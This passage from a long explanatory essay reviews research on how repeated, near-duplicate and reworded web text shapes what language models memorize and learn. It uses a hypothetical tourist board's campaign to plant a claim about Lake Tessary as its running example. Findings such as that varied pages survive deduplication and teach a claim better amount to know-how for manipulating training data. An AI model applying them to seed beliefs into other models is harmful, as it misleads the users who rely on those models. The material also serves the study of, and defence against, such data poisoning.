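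An outsider repeating the count for a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have to know how often the company's crawler returns to a page, how much of a site's own text remains after extraction, and whether the company compares captures from different years. They would also need to know its rule for what to keep and how it weighted the data before training. Depending on the answers, a notice that stayed on one website for ten years might enter the training data once, 90 times or not at all.

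## What repeated text does to a model: word-for-word recall and lost quality

Copies of a text that survive deduplication make a model much more likely to reproduce it word for word (verbatim memorization). When repeated text makes up a large share of the training data, it also makes the model worse at predicting other text.

### How researchers test for memorization

The usual test gives a model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it produces the rest. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a passage *s* extractable with *k* tokens of context if a *k*-token opening *p* directly precedes *s* in the training text and the model, given *p*, produces exactly *s* when it picks the most likely token at every step. For the 270-token Lake Tessary notice, a test might supply the first 220 tokens and check whether the model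 produces the last 50.

In a test of word-for-word recall, a single wrong comma counts as a failure. But the test can overstate memorization, because any competent model can continue a list of consecutive numbers or a stock phrase. Carlini and colleagues therefore gave the openings of the same passages to models trained on different text, to see how many they could complete without having memorized them.

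Membership inference looks for fainter traces. It tries to tell whether a text was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it. The starting point is the model's loss on the text, which measures how badly the model predicts it. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, the loss is

−(log *q*₁ + log *q*₂ + … + log *q*ₙ) / *n*.

A model's low loss on a text may only mean that the text is easy to predict, so researchers often divide that loss by a second model's loss on the same text. An unusually low ratio suggests that the first model trained on the text.

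Researchers grade such a test by trying it on some texts that were in the training data and some that weren't. The detection score (formally, the area under the ROC curve) is the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to have been in the training data than a random other text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Ten copies against one

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, studied what models reproduce without a prompt. They counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data of several models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, then counted how often the same sequences appeared in a large amount of text generated by the models.

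On average, the models generated a passage that occurred ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurred once. If they had matched the frequencies in the training data, they would have generated it only ten times as often. Even so, they generated repeated passages far less often than the training data contained them, and only about one in 1,000 generated passages was a copy of training text.

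Membership inference showed the same pattern. All three tests that Kandpal and colleagues tried were close to guessing on passages that occurred once, but detection scores reached 0.90 on passages with many copies.

If ten times as many copies produce 1,000 times as much output, and the relationship is equally steep throughout, output grows with the cube of the number of copies, so doubling the copies would multiply it by eight. Doubling the number of passes over the data also doubles a text's exposures, but when Kandpal and colleagues did this for their smallest model, output only tripled. One possible reason for the gap is that passages with many copies differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being simpler or having many near-duplicates that the count left out. Those differences don't affect the comparison between passes, because an extra pass repeats the same passages.

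### Copies, model size and the length of the opening

Carlini and colleagues ran continuation tests on the GPT-Neo family, open models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile, a public text collection of 825 gigabytes. They grouped its passages by number of copies and took 1,000 from each group, because a random sample would have included little heavily repeated text.

The share of passages that a model completed rose log-linearly with the number of copies. Going from 10 copies to 100 added about as many percentage points as going from 100 to 1,000, which takes ten times as many extra copies.

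This result is compatible with the steep rise that Kandpal and colleagues found because the two teams measured different things. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often a passage appears in unprompted output, a frequency that starts near zero and can grow a thousandfold without becoming large. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of passages for which the memorized continuation had become the most likely one. That share cannot exceed 100%, and the easiest passages reach that point first.

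Larger models memorized more. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of test passages a model could complete by 19 percentage points. Better guessing by larger models does not alone explain this. The GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed 40% of the passages, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed about 6%. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, common phrases and repetitions of a few tokens.

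The largest model also completed more of the passages when given a longer opening, 33% after 50 tokens and 65% after 450. Some memorized text is therefore hard to find unless the tester already has most of it.

*Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports the same log-linear rise in memorization with copies and model size, and that structurally complex passages are harder to memorize when they have few copies. At moderate numbers of copies, large models still memorized complex passages slightly less often than simple ones, but small models memorized them slightly more often.

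The largest GPT-Neo model failed to exactly complete some passages that had thousands of copies in the Pile, though in many cases it got only a few unimportant characters wrong. Memorization also depends on the kind of training. Google's T5 models learn to fill in missing tokens instead of continuing a text. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters had memorized 3.5% of passages with 100 copies, compared with 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion, although the two tests weren't identical.

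A notice that one site leaves online for ten years could have 90 surviving copies. If the notice behaved like the average passage in the test that produced the 53.6% figure, a similar model might have roughly an even chance of finishing it. But the test prompted the model with 150 tokens, more than half the length of the notice, while a user who asks whether the lake is safe supplies none of the notice's text.

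The estimate is also uncertain for today's models. They have many more parameters, which should help recall, but they train on far more text, so other material may overwrite some of what they learned from the notice.

### Recall after deduplication

Lee and colleagues tested how removing copies affects memorization. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each, one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated passages of 50 tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a generated token as memorized if it belonged to a run of at least 50 tokens that also occurred in the training data.

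| Training data | Memorized output, one pass | Memorized output, two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926% | 1.571% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189% | 0.264% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.138% | 0.168% |

Deduplication reduced memorized output by a factor of 10 to 14 after one pass over the training data and by a factor of 6 to 9 after two, partly because the models trained on deduplicated text copied more once they had been trained on each text a second time.

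Kandpal and colleagues retested two of these models by searching a million generated texts for passages of at least 400 characters that matched their training text. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced about one-twentieth as much of its training text as the one trained on the original C4.

Carlini and colleagues gave the same family of models the openings of passages to continue. For passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, removing repeated passages cut the share that the models completed from 3.6% to 1.2%. Removal helped for passages with up to about 100 copies but not for those with more. They suspect that any method fast enough for such a large dataset misses some duplicates, and the most widely copied text presumably has the most copies left.

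Carlini and colleagues also tested Meta's OPT models, whose training data overlapped with the Pile but had been deduplicated. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model completed a smaller share of the passages than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Deduplication may explain this, but the training datasets also differed in other ways, and the researchers could not separate the causes.

### Passages seen once, and current products

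Models can sometimes memorize text without repetition. Carlini and colleagues found some rare passages that the 6-billion-parameter model could complete, though these tended to be easy to predict. In 2025, researchers who followed models through pretraining confirmed that repeated passages made up most of what the models memorized. But they also found many passages that a model had trained on only once and could still reproduce at the end of training. Models seemed to forget some passages for a while, then could reproduce them again without another exposure. A test at a single point in training can therefore miss text that the model has memorized.

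Commercial models can also store long texts. The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford and Yale found large portions of text stored in OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The finding doesn't show how many copies that takes, because outsiders don't know how often these texts appeared in the training data. A famous text may be on hundreds of websites, in many scanned editions and in thousands of quotations, and a developer may also choose to repeat it.

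### Near-copies also add to recall

Kandpal and colleagues counted only identical passages. Researchers at Imperial College London planted their own passages in training text to test whether slightly different versions reinforce one another. They were studying copyright traps, unique artificial passages that an author adds to a work before publishing it. If a model later predicts the trap unusually well, the author has evidence that the developer trained on the work. But a trap needs many copies to be detectable, up to 1,000 in earlier research, and deduplication is likely to remove them.

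Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, generated 100 passages of 100 tokens each and placed ten copies of every passage in one of 100 public-domain books. They then continued training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books for one pass. For comparison, they ran versions in which nine of the ten copies had some tokens replaced, and one in which each passage appeared only once. They used membership inference to see how well the model remembered the original passages:

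| What the book contained | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| One original, nine copies with 4 tokens changed | 0.87 |
| One original, nine copies with 32 tokens changed | 0.68 |
| One original | 0.59 |

Copies with four changed tokens were almost as effective as exact ones, and even copies with about a third of their tokens changed had some effect. If only exact copies had an effect, both sets of altered copies would have scored about 0.59.

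Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, introduced the exact duplicate equivalent, which measures how much one altered copy counts relative to an exact one. The detection score can't show this directly because it doesn't rise in equal steps with the number of copies. The researchers therefore trained models on increasing numbers of exact copies and recorded the score for each number. They could then look up how many exact copies would produce the same score as a given set of altered ones. If nine altered copies add as much to the score as six exact ones, each altered copy counts as 6/9, or 0.67, of an exact copy.

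They estimate that a near-copy can be worth as much as 0.8 of an exact copy. In four models from different developers, a near-copy was worth 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy when ten of its 100 tokens were replaced, and 0.13 to 0.19 when half were replaced. If the Lake Tessary notice appeared once in its original form and nine times with a tenth of its tokens changed, the ten versions would therefore help recall about as much as seven exact copies.

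### Wording matters more than meaning

Shilov and colleagues then asked whether an altered copy helps because it says the same thing or because it uses the same words. They compared replacements that suited the sentence with random ones, and also had three language models paraphrase the passages. The values below are for GPT-Neo with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Altered copy of a 100-token passage | Worth, in exact copies |
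|---|---|
| 10 tokens replaced with plausible ones | 0.65 |
| 10 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.54 |
| 15 tokens replaced with random ones | 0.43 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

A passage made partly nonsensical by 15 random tokens improved recall of the original more than any of the fluent paraphrases did. The paraphrases helped in proportion to how much of the original wording they kept. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared an average of 29 four-token sequences with the original, compared with 16 for Mistral's and 8 for Llama's.

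These models had at most about 3 billion parameters, and the researchers only continued training existing models. Shilov and colleagues note that larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning. The gradient experiment in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this, because translations produced gradients more like those of copies in stronger models. But similar gradients don't show that a model can recite one text after training on another, and nobody has repeated the mosaic experiment on a large model.

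The evidence so far suggests that 1,000 pages stating the Lake Tessary claim in different words would do little to help a model recite the notice.

### What this means for the earlier experiments

Near-copies complicate the studies that relied on repetition already present in web text. Shilov and colleagues sampled repeated passages from the Pile and found that almost 30% had at least one other version that differed in at most four of 100 tokens. Among passages with 32 exact copies, one in ten also had more than 32 such near-copies.

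The numbers are larger in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token collection, even though its builders had already removed near-duplicate documents. Passages with about 1,000 exact copies had roughly 4,000 more versions that differed by at most 14 edits. If each of those counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they would add the equivalent of 2,400 copies. Many came from templates, such as Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts.

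The effect that Carlini and colleagues measured for 1,000 copies may therefore come from several thousand. Their finding that recall rises with repetition still holds, since the planted passages show it too, but their curve probably overstates the effect of each exact copy.

*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reports that a model can complete a passage word for word even when the usual search for shared runs of words finds no match in its training data. Near-copies may explain this, because a model might assemble the passage from overlapping versions that a search for the exact passage would miss.

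Repeated text also poses a privacy risk. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, gives the example of someone who updates tax documents with a chatbot every month. If the company trains on those conversations, the training data may contain many versions of the same private details, even though no two documents are identical.

### When the whole dataset repeats

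Beyond word-for-word recall, the effect of repetition on a model depends on how much text is repeated and how often. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, studied the mildest case, in which every text is repeated equally often. They trained more than 400 models with up to about 9 billion parameters, some on a large dataset once and others on a smaller part of it several times, and measured the loss on held-out text.

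A few passes cost almost nothing. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that made a single pass over 178 billion. To describe what happens with more passes, Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R** × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R**)).

Here *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of new text that would be equally useful. The constant *R** came out at about 15, which gives the following values:

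| Passes over the data | Worth, in passes over new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

The formula limits the value of repeated data to 16 times its size in new text, however many passes a developer makes. Training can go worse than the formula predicts. In some runs with many passes, such as 44, the loss began to rise partway through.

Mass reposting is a different case, because it repeats a few texts many times and leaves the rest alone.

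### When a small part repeats

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic tested the effect of repeated text in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). In their main experiment, the model saw 90% of its training tokens once, and the other 10% came from a small pool of text repeated many times. When the pool was 0.1% the size of the training run and repeated 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than a model half its size trained without the repetition.

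Repeating a text a few times did little harm, and so did repeating a tiny pool of text a huge number of times. The harm was greatest between these extremes, at about the point where the model had almost finished memorizing the repeated text. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a medium-sized pool is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

Repetition particularly damaged models' ability to copy text from their own input. The researchers measured this by giving models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row, which should make the later copies easy to predict. When only 3% of training tokens were repeated, the worst-affected models did as well on this test as normal models a third of their size, although their general loss had hardly changed.

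Models normally do this kind of copying with induction heads, internal components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it then will follow it again. These heads were weaker in the models trained on repeated text. The researchers think these models had shifted from learning general methods towards storing particular passages.

After further training on other text, the models forgot the repeated passages but still did worse on the new text than models trained on it from scratch. A publisher who gets a model to recall a text by repeating it could therefore lose that recall in later training, and the developer would still have a weaker model.

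### The worst number of repeats

Hernandez and colleagues trained models of every size on 100 billion tokens, which makes the results for small and large models hard to compare. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment but scaled the amount of text to each model's size. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. In the standard setting, each model received 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently.

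The researchers again devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied only the size of the document pool and how often each document appeared. For the largest model, that 10% came to about 690 million tokens. Each document appeared 10 times with a pool of 69 million tokens, 155 times with a pool of 4.4 million, or 3,000 times with a pool of 230,000. They scattered the copies at random among the other documents and tested each model on about 150 million tokens it had never seen.

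For every model size, loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats, about 155 for the largest model and about 1,400 for the smallest. Across the experiments, the highest loss was 1.0% to 4.2% higher than that of a model trained without repeats.

Such increases look small, but they are expensive to make up. Chudnovsky and colleagues fitted a curve to their models without repeats, which relates loss *L* to the amount of computation *C*:

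*L* = 2.365 + 664,700 × *C*^(−0.317).

No amount of computation brings the loss below 2.365, so training can reduce only the excess above that level. In the largest model's worst case, this excess was about 0.65. According to the curve, a clean run with the same computation would have reduced it to about 0.57. The difference is less than 3% of the total loss, but the curve is so shallow that a clean run could have reached 0.65 with 67% of the computation. The repeats in effect wasted a third of the computation, although they took up only a tenth of it. For the smallest model, they wasted 19% in the worst case.

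The curve rests on only six runs, so the researchers treat the exact percentages as estimates and the peak as the firm result. They also found a similar peak in linear regression, a much simpler method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of measurements. This suggests that the peak may not depend on anything peculiar to language models. They gave the regression only some of the relevant measurements. In a limited sample, the missing measurements happen to vary with the available ones, and the regression fits these coincidences as if they were real patterns. Coincidences from different examples partly cancel out, but each copy of an example adds weight to the same coincidence.

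The effect of repeated text on the largest models is less certain. Over the sizes tested, the most harmful number of repeats fell almost in inverse proportion to the number of parameters. Extending that trend to a model with more than about 60 billion parameters would put the worst case at less than one repeat, which makes no sense. Chudnovsky and colleagues therefore treat the trend as a sign that the amount of text a model can memorize grows faster than the computation used to train it, rather than as a way to predict exact numbers for very large models.

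### Why the publisher's identity doesn't matter

A developer can remove repeated text without judging who published it or why. Chudnovsky and colleagues sampled their repeated documents from an ordinary educational collection, and the harm came from how often those documents recurred. Repeated wedding advertisements, software licences and government talking points would all take up a model's capacity in the same way.

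A single campaign is unlikely to cause damage on this scale. A thousand copies of the Lake Tessary notice would be a tiny fraction of a large collection, whereas repeated text made up a tenth of the training data in the experiments. In the worst case for the largest model, the repeated pool was as long as about 16,000 different notices. But Lee and colleagues' searches of C4 and RealNews suggest that the web as a whole contains enough repetition to matter, although most of the repeated passages they found probably had far fewer than 155 copies.

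FineWeb got better results with some repeats left in, but this doesn't contradict these experiments, because its test models saw few texts more than once. The results of Muennighoff and colleagues also suggest that repeating a text a handful of times does little harm. Together, these findings support keeping a few copies of good text and removing the rest when there are hundreds, which is roughly what the copy budgets used at Tencent do.

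Copies that escape removal can still serve the first of the tourist board's three possible aims, word-for-word recall. A model that has seen the notice 100 times is far more likely to be able to finish it from its opening words than one that has seen it once. But the tests behind this evidence only compare strings of tokens or measure how predictable a passage is. They don't measure the board's other two aims, which are for the model to know the claim and to change what it believes or does.

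## Learning a claim: repeated text against reworded text

The tourist board's second aim is for a model to know its claim about Lake Tessary. Being able to recite a text is different from being able to answer questions about it.

Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, tested whether a model that learns facts in one wording can recall them in another. They trained RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on 100,000 sentences of the form "X was born in Y" and 100,000 of the form "X died in Y", until it filled in 98% of the places correctly. Then they reworded the birthplace sentences. Adding an exclamation mark lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, turning the sentence into a question lowered it to 32%, and using "X is from Y" lowered it to 20%. After training on up to 500 examples of a new phrasing, the model reached about 90% accuracy even for phrasings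 unlike the original, which shows that it had stored the birthplaces but needed more training to retrieve them from a different wording.

### A hundred thousand invented people

Repeated training on the same text is not always enough for a model to learn a claim. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and used templates to write a six-sentence biography of each. The sentences gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work, always in that order.

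They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only these biographies, for 540 passes, until it could reproduce them almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it (gave it a short round of further training) on questions and answers about half of the people. When tested on questions about the other half, it answered 9.7% correctly. A model more than five times as large also failed after 1,350 passes.

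More than half of that 9.7% came from dates of birth, which the model got right 33% of the time. The date of birth always came straight after the name.

Allen-Zhu and Li then varied the biographies and kept the model and training settings the same:

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, reworded, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
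| Five, reworded and in different orders | 96.6% |

Changing only the order of the sentences helped more than changing only their wording. Adding French translations raised accuracy to about 40%.

### Where the model stores a fact

To explain these results, Allen-Zhu and Li examined the numbers that the model computes internally at each word of a biography. They trained a simple classifier at several points in the text to predict a fact, such as the person's employer, from those numbers alone. If the classifier succeeds right after the name, the model has linked the employer to the name, but if it succeeds only later, the link depends on something else in the text.

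In the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the combination of details that came before it: the person's birthday, town, university and subject. A question gives only the person's name, without those details. In the model trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the classifier was almost perfect right after the person's name. The sentences before a fact differed between versions, so the name was the most dependable clue.

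The same thing could happen with the notice. If every copy mentions the car park, then the opening hours, then the water, a model may learn to predict "safe for swimming" from the sentence about opening hours instead of from "Lake Tessary".

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) proposes a related mechanism, in which a model predicting a word gives most weight to earlier words that occur with few different answers. A person's name would therefore get more weight than "was born in", because the name occurs with one birthplace and the phrase with thousands. In tests on two small pretrained models, varied formats made the models' answers more consistent across phrasings.

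*How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which reuses the design of the invented biographies, also treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge. But a model can learn to link facts to names from text about other people. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Mixing questions and answers about half of the people into pretraining similarly gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half. The added text had to resemble the biographies, since general text from Wikipedia and books did not solve the problem.

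The web contains varied descriptions of many other lakes, so a model trained on it may be able to use a fact about Lake Tessary that appears in only one wording in its training data. Such a model would probably learn the claim from identical copies of the notice better than the biography model's failure suggests.

### Invented facts in ordinary pretraining

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested a model that had already read a great deal. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. The model trained on 40 of the passages ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. It trained on another 40 in a different paraphrase each time, and on a third 40 only once. (A step is one update of the parameters, after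 one batch of text.)

At every step, the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the correct ending of three kinds of sentence: sentences taken directly from the passage, reworded versions of those sentences, and sentences that required the model to combine several facts.

Each exposure immediately raised these probabilities, which then gradually fell until the next exposure. Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases on all three kinds of sentence, including the reworded ones. This is the opposite of what the biography experiment would suggest.

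**Forgetting.** The model usually lost the gains from identical copies faster. The loss followed the logarithm of the number of steps, so the model lost a roughly constant share of the original gain each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. For the 7-billion-parameter model, resumed after 500 billion tokens, the shares were:

| Test sentence | Lost after identical copies | Lost after paraphrases |
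|---|---|---|
| From the passage | 25% | 21% |
| Reworded | 25% | 23% |
| Combining facts | 20% | 15% |

About 1,000 steps after the last exposure, the two methods had left the model with similar gains. In a version resumed after 1.5 trillion tokens, gains on reworded sentences faded at the same rate under both methods, while gains on sentences that combined facts faded slightly faster after paraphrases. Paraphrases thus had a modest advantage in retention in this experiment, but none in the final result. The experiment also used different passages for each method, and measured probabilities without asking the model to answer questions.

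Chang and colleagues extended their forgetting curves to estimate when the whole gain would disappear. For identical copies, they estimated roughly 100 billion tokens in the middle version, whether the test used sentences from the passage or reworded ones. If a fact comes up less often than that, each gain fades before the next exposure can add to it. Ninety copies of the notice, spread evenly over 15 trillion tokens, would be 167 billion tokens apart, while a thousand varied pages that all survived deduplication would be 15 billion apart. The estimate is rough because it extends a line fitted to about 6 billion tokens of further training. Chang and colleagues also expect the true limit to vary with the number of related facts in the data. Still, the estimate suggests that varied pages may teach a claim better simply because more of them reach the model.

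### Rewording and batch size

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tried to explain why the two earlier experiments disagreed, and used much more complicated texts. They collected 12 computer science papers, 12 opinions from US federal appeals courts and 12 medical case reports, all published after the training data for OLMo-2 ended. A search of that data for the documents' titles and sample sentences found no matches. The team continued training OLMo-2 models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters for 100 steps, putting text about the documents in every batch and filling the rest with general web text.

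They compared four kinds of training text:

- the original documents
- the originals and nine paraphrases of each
- the originals, the paraphrases and auxiliary views
- auxiliary views only

An auxiliary view presents the same content as another kind of text. Here, a language model wrote textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions with answers about each document. All four conditions contained the same number of tokens about the documents, so extra training could not explain any advantage of the auxiliary views.

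The tests included factual questions, which could be answered from one sentence of the original, and inference questions, which required the model to work out something the original didn't state. If the notice says that swimming is safe from June to September and that children under 12 need an adult with them, "When does the season end?" would be a factual question and "May two ten-year-olds swim alone in July?" would be an inference question.

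In a smaller run with six documents, the 7-billion-parameter model improved at inference up to about 20 exposures to the originals, then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. This run used a batch size of 64, meaning the model processed 64 stretches of text before each update. At a batch size of 256, repeating the originals worked almost as well as paraphrasing them.

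Lee, Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, in which a model learns the exact wording of its training text at the expense of knowledge it can use elsewhere. Paraphrases reduce overfitting by varying the wording, and large batches reduce it by including a much larger amount of general text in each update. A developer who already uses large batches therefore gains little from paraphrases.

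Batch size could explain why the earlier experiments disagree. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of about 49,000 tokens and found a very large benefit from rewording, while Chang and colleagues used batches of about 4.2 million tokens and found almost none.

Batch size is probably not the whole explanation. Chang and colleagues also ran their experiment at a batch size of 128, and the model forgot identical copies and paraphrases at nearly the same rate. But their passages had only ten exposures each, and in the newer study repetition began to do harm at about 20. The biography model had hundreds of exposures and no other text from which to learn how to link facts to names.

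Small batches are common in fine-tuning, and rewording helps a lot there. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using one example per batch, in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They taught each fact either by repeating one statement in two fixed formats or with 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and imagined situations.

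One test question was whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. An answer that gives only the fact that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C includes the relevant fact without using it. The share of answers that at least included the relevant fact was higher than the share that were correct, by 26 to 28 percentage points after training on repeated statements and by 3 to 4 points after training on varied examples. More repetition did not consistently help the models use the facts.

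O'Neill and colleagues also taught a model 20 facts in a row, then tested it on the first 19. It answered 1% of the questions correctly after repeated statements and 46% after varied examples. A follow-up experiment showed that this difference came from the format of the later facts. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about an earlier fact when later facts came as repeated statements, and 44% to 48% when they came as varied examples, however it had learned the earlier fact. A model's retention of a publisher's claim may therefore depend less on how the publisher worded it than on what the model is trained on afterwards.

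### Different kinds of text

Pretraining uses large batches, so the most relevant test in the study by Lee, Huang and colleagues is one that imitates pretraining. They resumed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model late in its original training, with the original data and settings and a batch size of 1,024. These are its scores on multiple-choice questions after 100 steps:

| Text about the documents | Factual questions | Inference questions |
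|---|---|---|
| None (before the added training) | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Originals, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

On the 322 inference questions, the models trained on originals and on paraphrases differed by about one question, while the model trained only on auxiliary views answered about 28 more than the one trained on the originals. Repeating the originals barely improved inference, although the token totals for the main runs suggest that the model trained on each of them about 195 times.

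The gain on factual questions is more surprising, because those questions came from sentences in the originals. The model trained only on auxiliary views picked the right answer most often. But it gave a lower probability to the exact words that completed an original statement than the model trained on the originals did. Shilov and colleagues found something similar in their work on near-copies, where paraphrases did little to help a model recall the original passage.

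Lee, Huang and colleagues found that the exact answers to the factual tests appeared less often in the auxiliary views (0.11 times per 1,000 tokens) than in the originals (0.39 times), so the auxiliary views did not help by containing those answers more often.

Another possible explanation is that the model that wrote the auxiliary views added knowledge of its own. To test this, the researchers had 11 combinations of models and settings write the views. All 11 sets beat paraphrases on factual questions, and a model's own knowledge of the subject made no clear difference. The model that scored lowest on the subject produced the most effective set. Combinations that produced more text tended to get better results, even though training used the same number of tokens for every set. A longer set is repeated fewer times to reach that number, so variety may explain this too.

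Textbook chapters, blog posts, and questions with answers worked about equally well. Model size made a larger difference. The 1-billion-parameter model gained little from auxiliary views, but the 7-billion-parameter model showed an advantage, which increased with model size up to 32 billion. Kazdan and colleagues' gradient experiment suggests that stronger models treat a translation more like a copy, but these results don't suggest that larger models gain less from a change in the kind of text. Adding auxiliary views to paraphrases also improved multiple-choice scores in all five other models tested, which had 7 to 12 billion parameters. The gains on inference questions ranged from 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points.

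These experiments differ from real pretraining in important ways. They lasted 100 steps, so they don't show what the model would remember after trillions more tokens. If the run that imitated pretraining used as much text about the documents as the main runs did, that text filled about a tenth of every batch, whereas 1,000 pages about Lake Tessary would be a tiny part of any large collection. Language models also wrote nearly all the auxiliary views. For two documents, the team tried human-written views from the web and again found a benefit that grew with model size, but two documents are too few to establish that this holds generally.

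### A thousand rewordings or a thousand different pages

The argument's third premise is that differently worded texts escape removal and teach a claim better. The second half of that premise is too broad. If the tourist board has a program write 1,000 paraphrases of its notice, all still in the form of a notice, they may teach the claim little better than 1,000 identical copies would at the batch sizes used in pretraining. Their main advantage is that more of them survive deduplication.

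The swimmer's blog post, the newspaper item, the forum reply and the school's advice are closer to auxiliary views, because they connect the claim to other things a user might ask about, such as children, the weather or a day out. The evidence gives more reason to expect a benefit from these pages, though nobody has tested it for a claim as simple as "The water is safe for swimming". The documents in the experiment were long and technical, so there was much more for a textbook chapter to explain.

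Evidence from a large commercial model supports rewording somewhat more. The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. A blog post, *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), reports that Moonshot reworded factual text up to twice instead of repeating it over many passes, and that the model did better on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The rewritten versions differed in tone and style, so some may have been closer to auxiliary views than to plain paraphrases.

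Factual text may also lose its value quickly when repeated. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) compares repeated text with new text, with the total amount fixed. Repeating mathematical text four times instead of once made models only slightly worse at predicting other mathematical text. With Wikipedia text, performance fell sharply after two repeats. A developer with a limited supply of encyclopedic text therefore has a reason to rewrite it or look for more.

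### How many documents mention a fact

Studies of real web text show that models answer questions about a fact more accurately when more training documents mention it. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that named both the subject and the answer of trivia questions, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points, on average, with each tenfold increase in documents.

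People given the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so questions about obscure facts are probably not just harder. To test the effect directly, the researchers trained one model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4 and another on C4 without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, which suggests that those documents caused the first model's higher accuracy.

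The count only roughly measures how often a text states a fact. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports a similar pattern for OLMo across several languages. After about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance of correct recall was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The pattern appeared early in pretraining.

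If Lake Tessary followed the BLOOM trend, going from ten pages to 1,000 would raise the chance of a correct answer by about 20 percentage points. But these studies count documents without separating copies from independent pages. Ten thousand documents about Dante and Florence include encyclopedia entries, travel guides, school essays and lecture notes, as well as mirrors of the same article. The trend therefore reflects varied wordings and kinds of text, and 1,000 copies of one notice could produce a much smaller gain.

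## Many varied documents with one message: changing what a model believes and does

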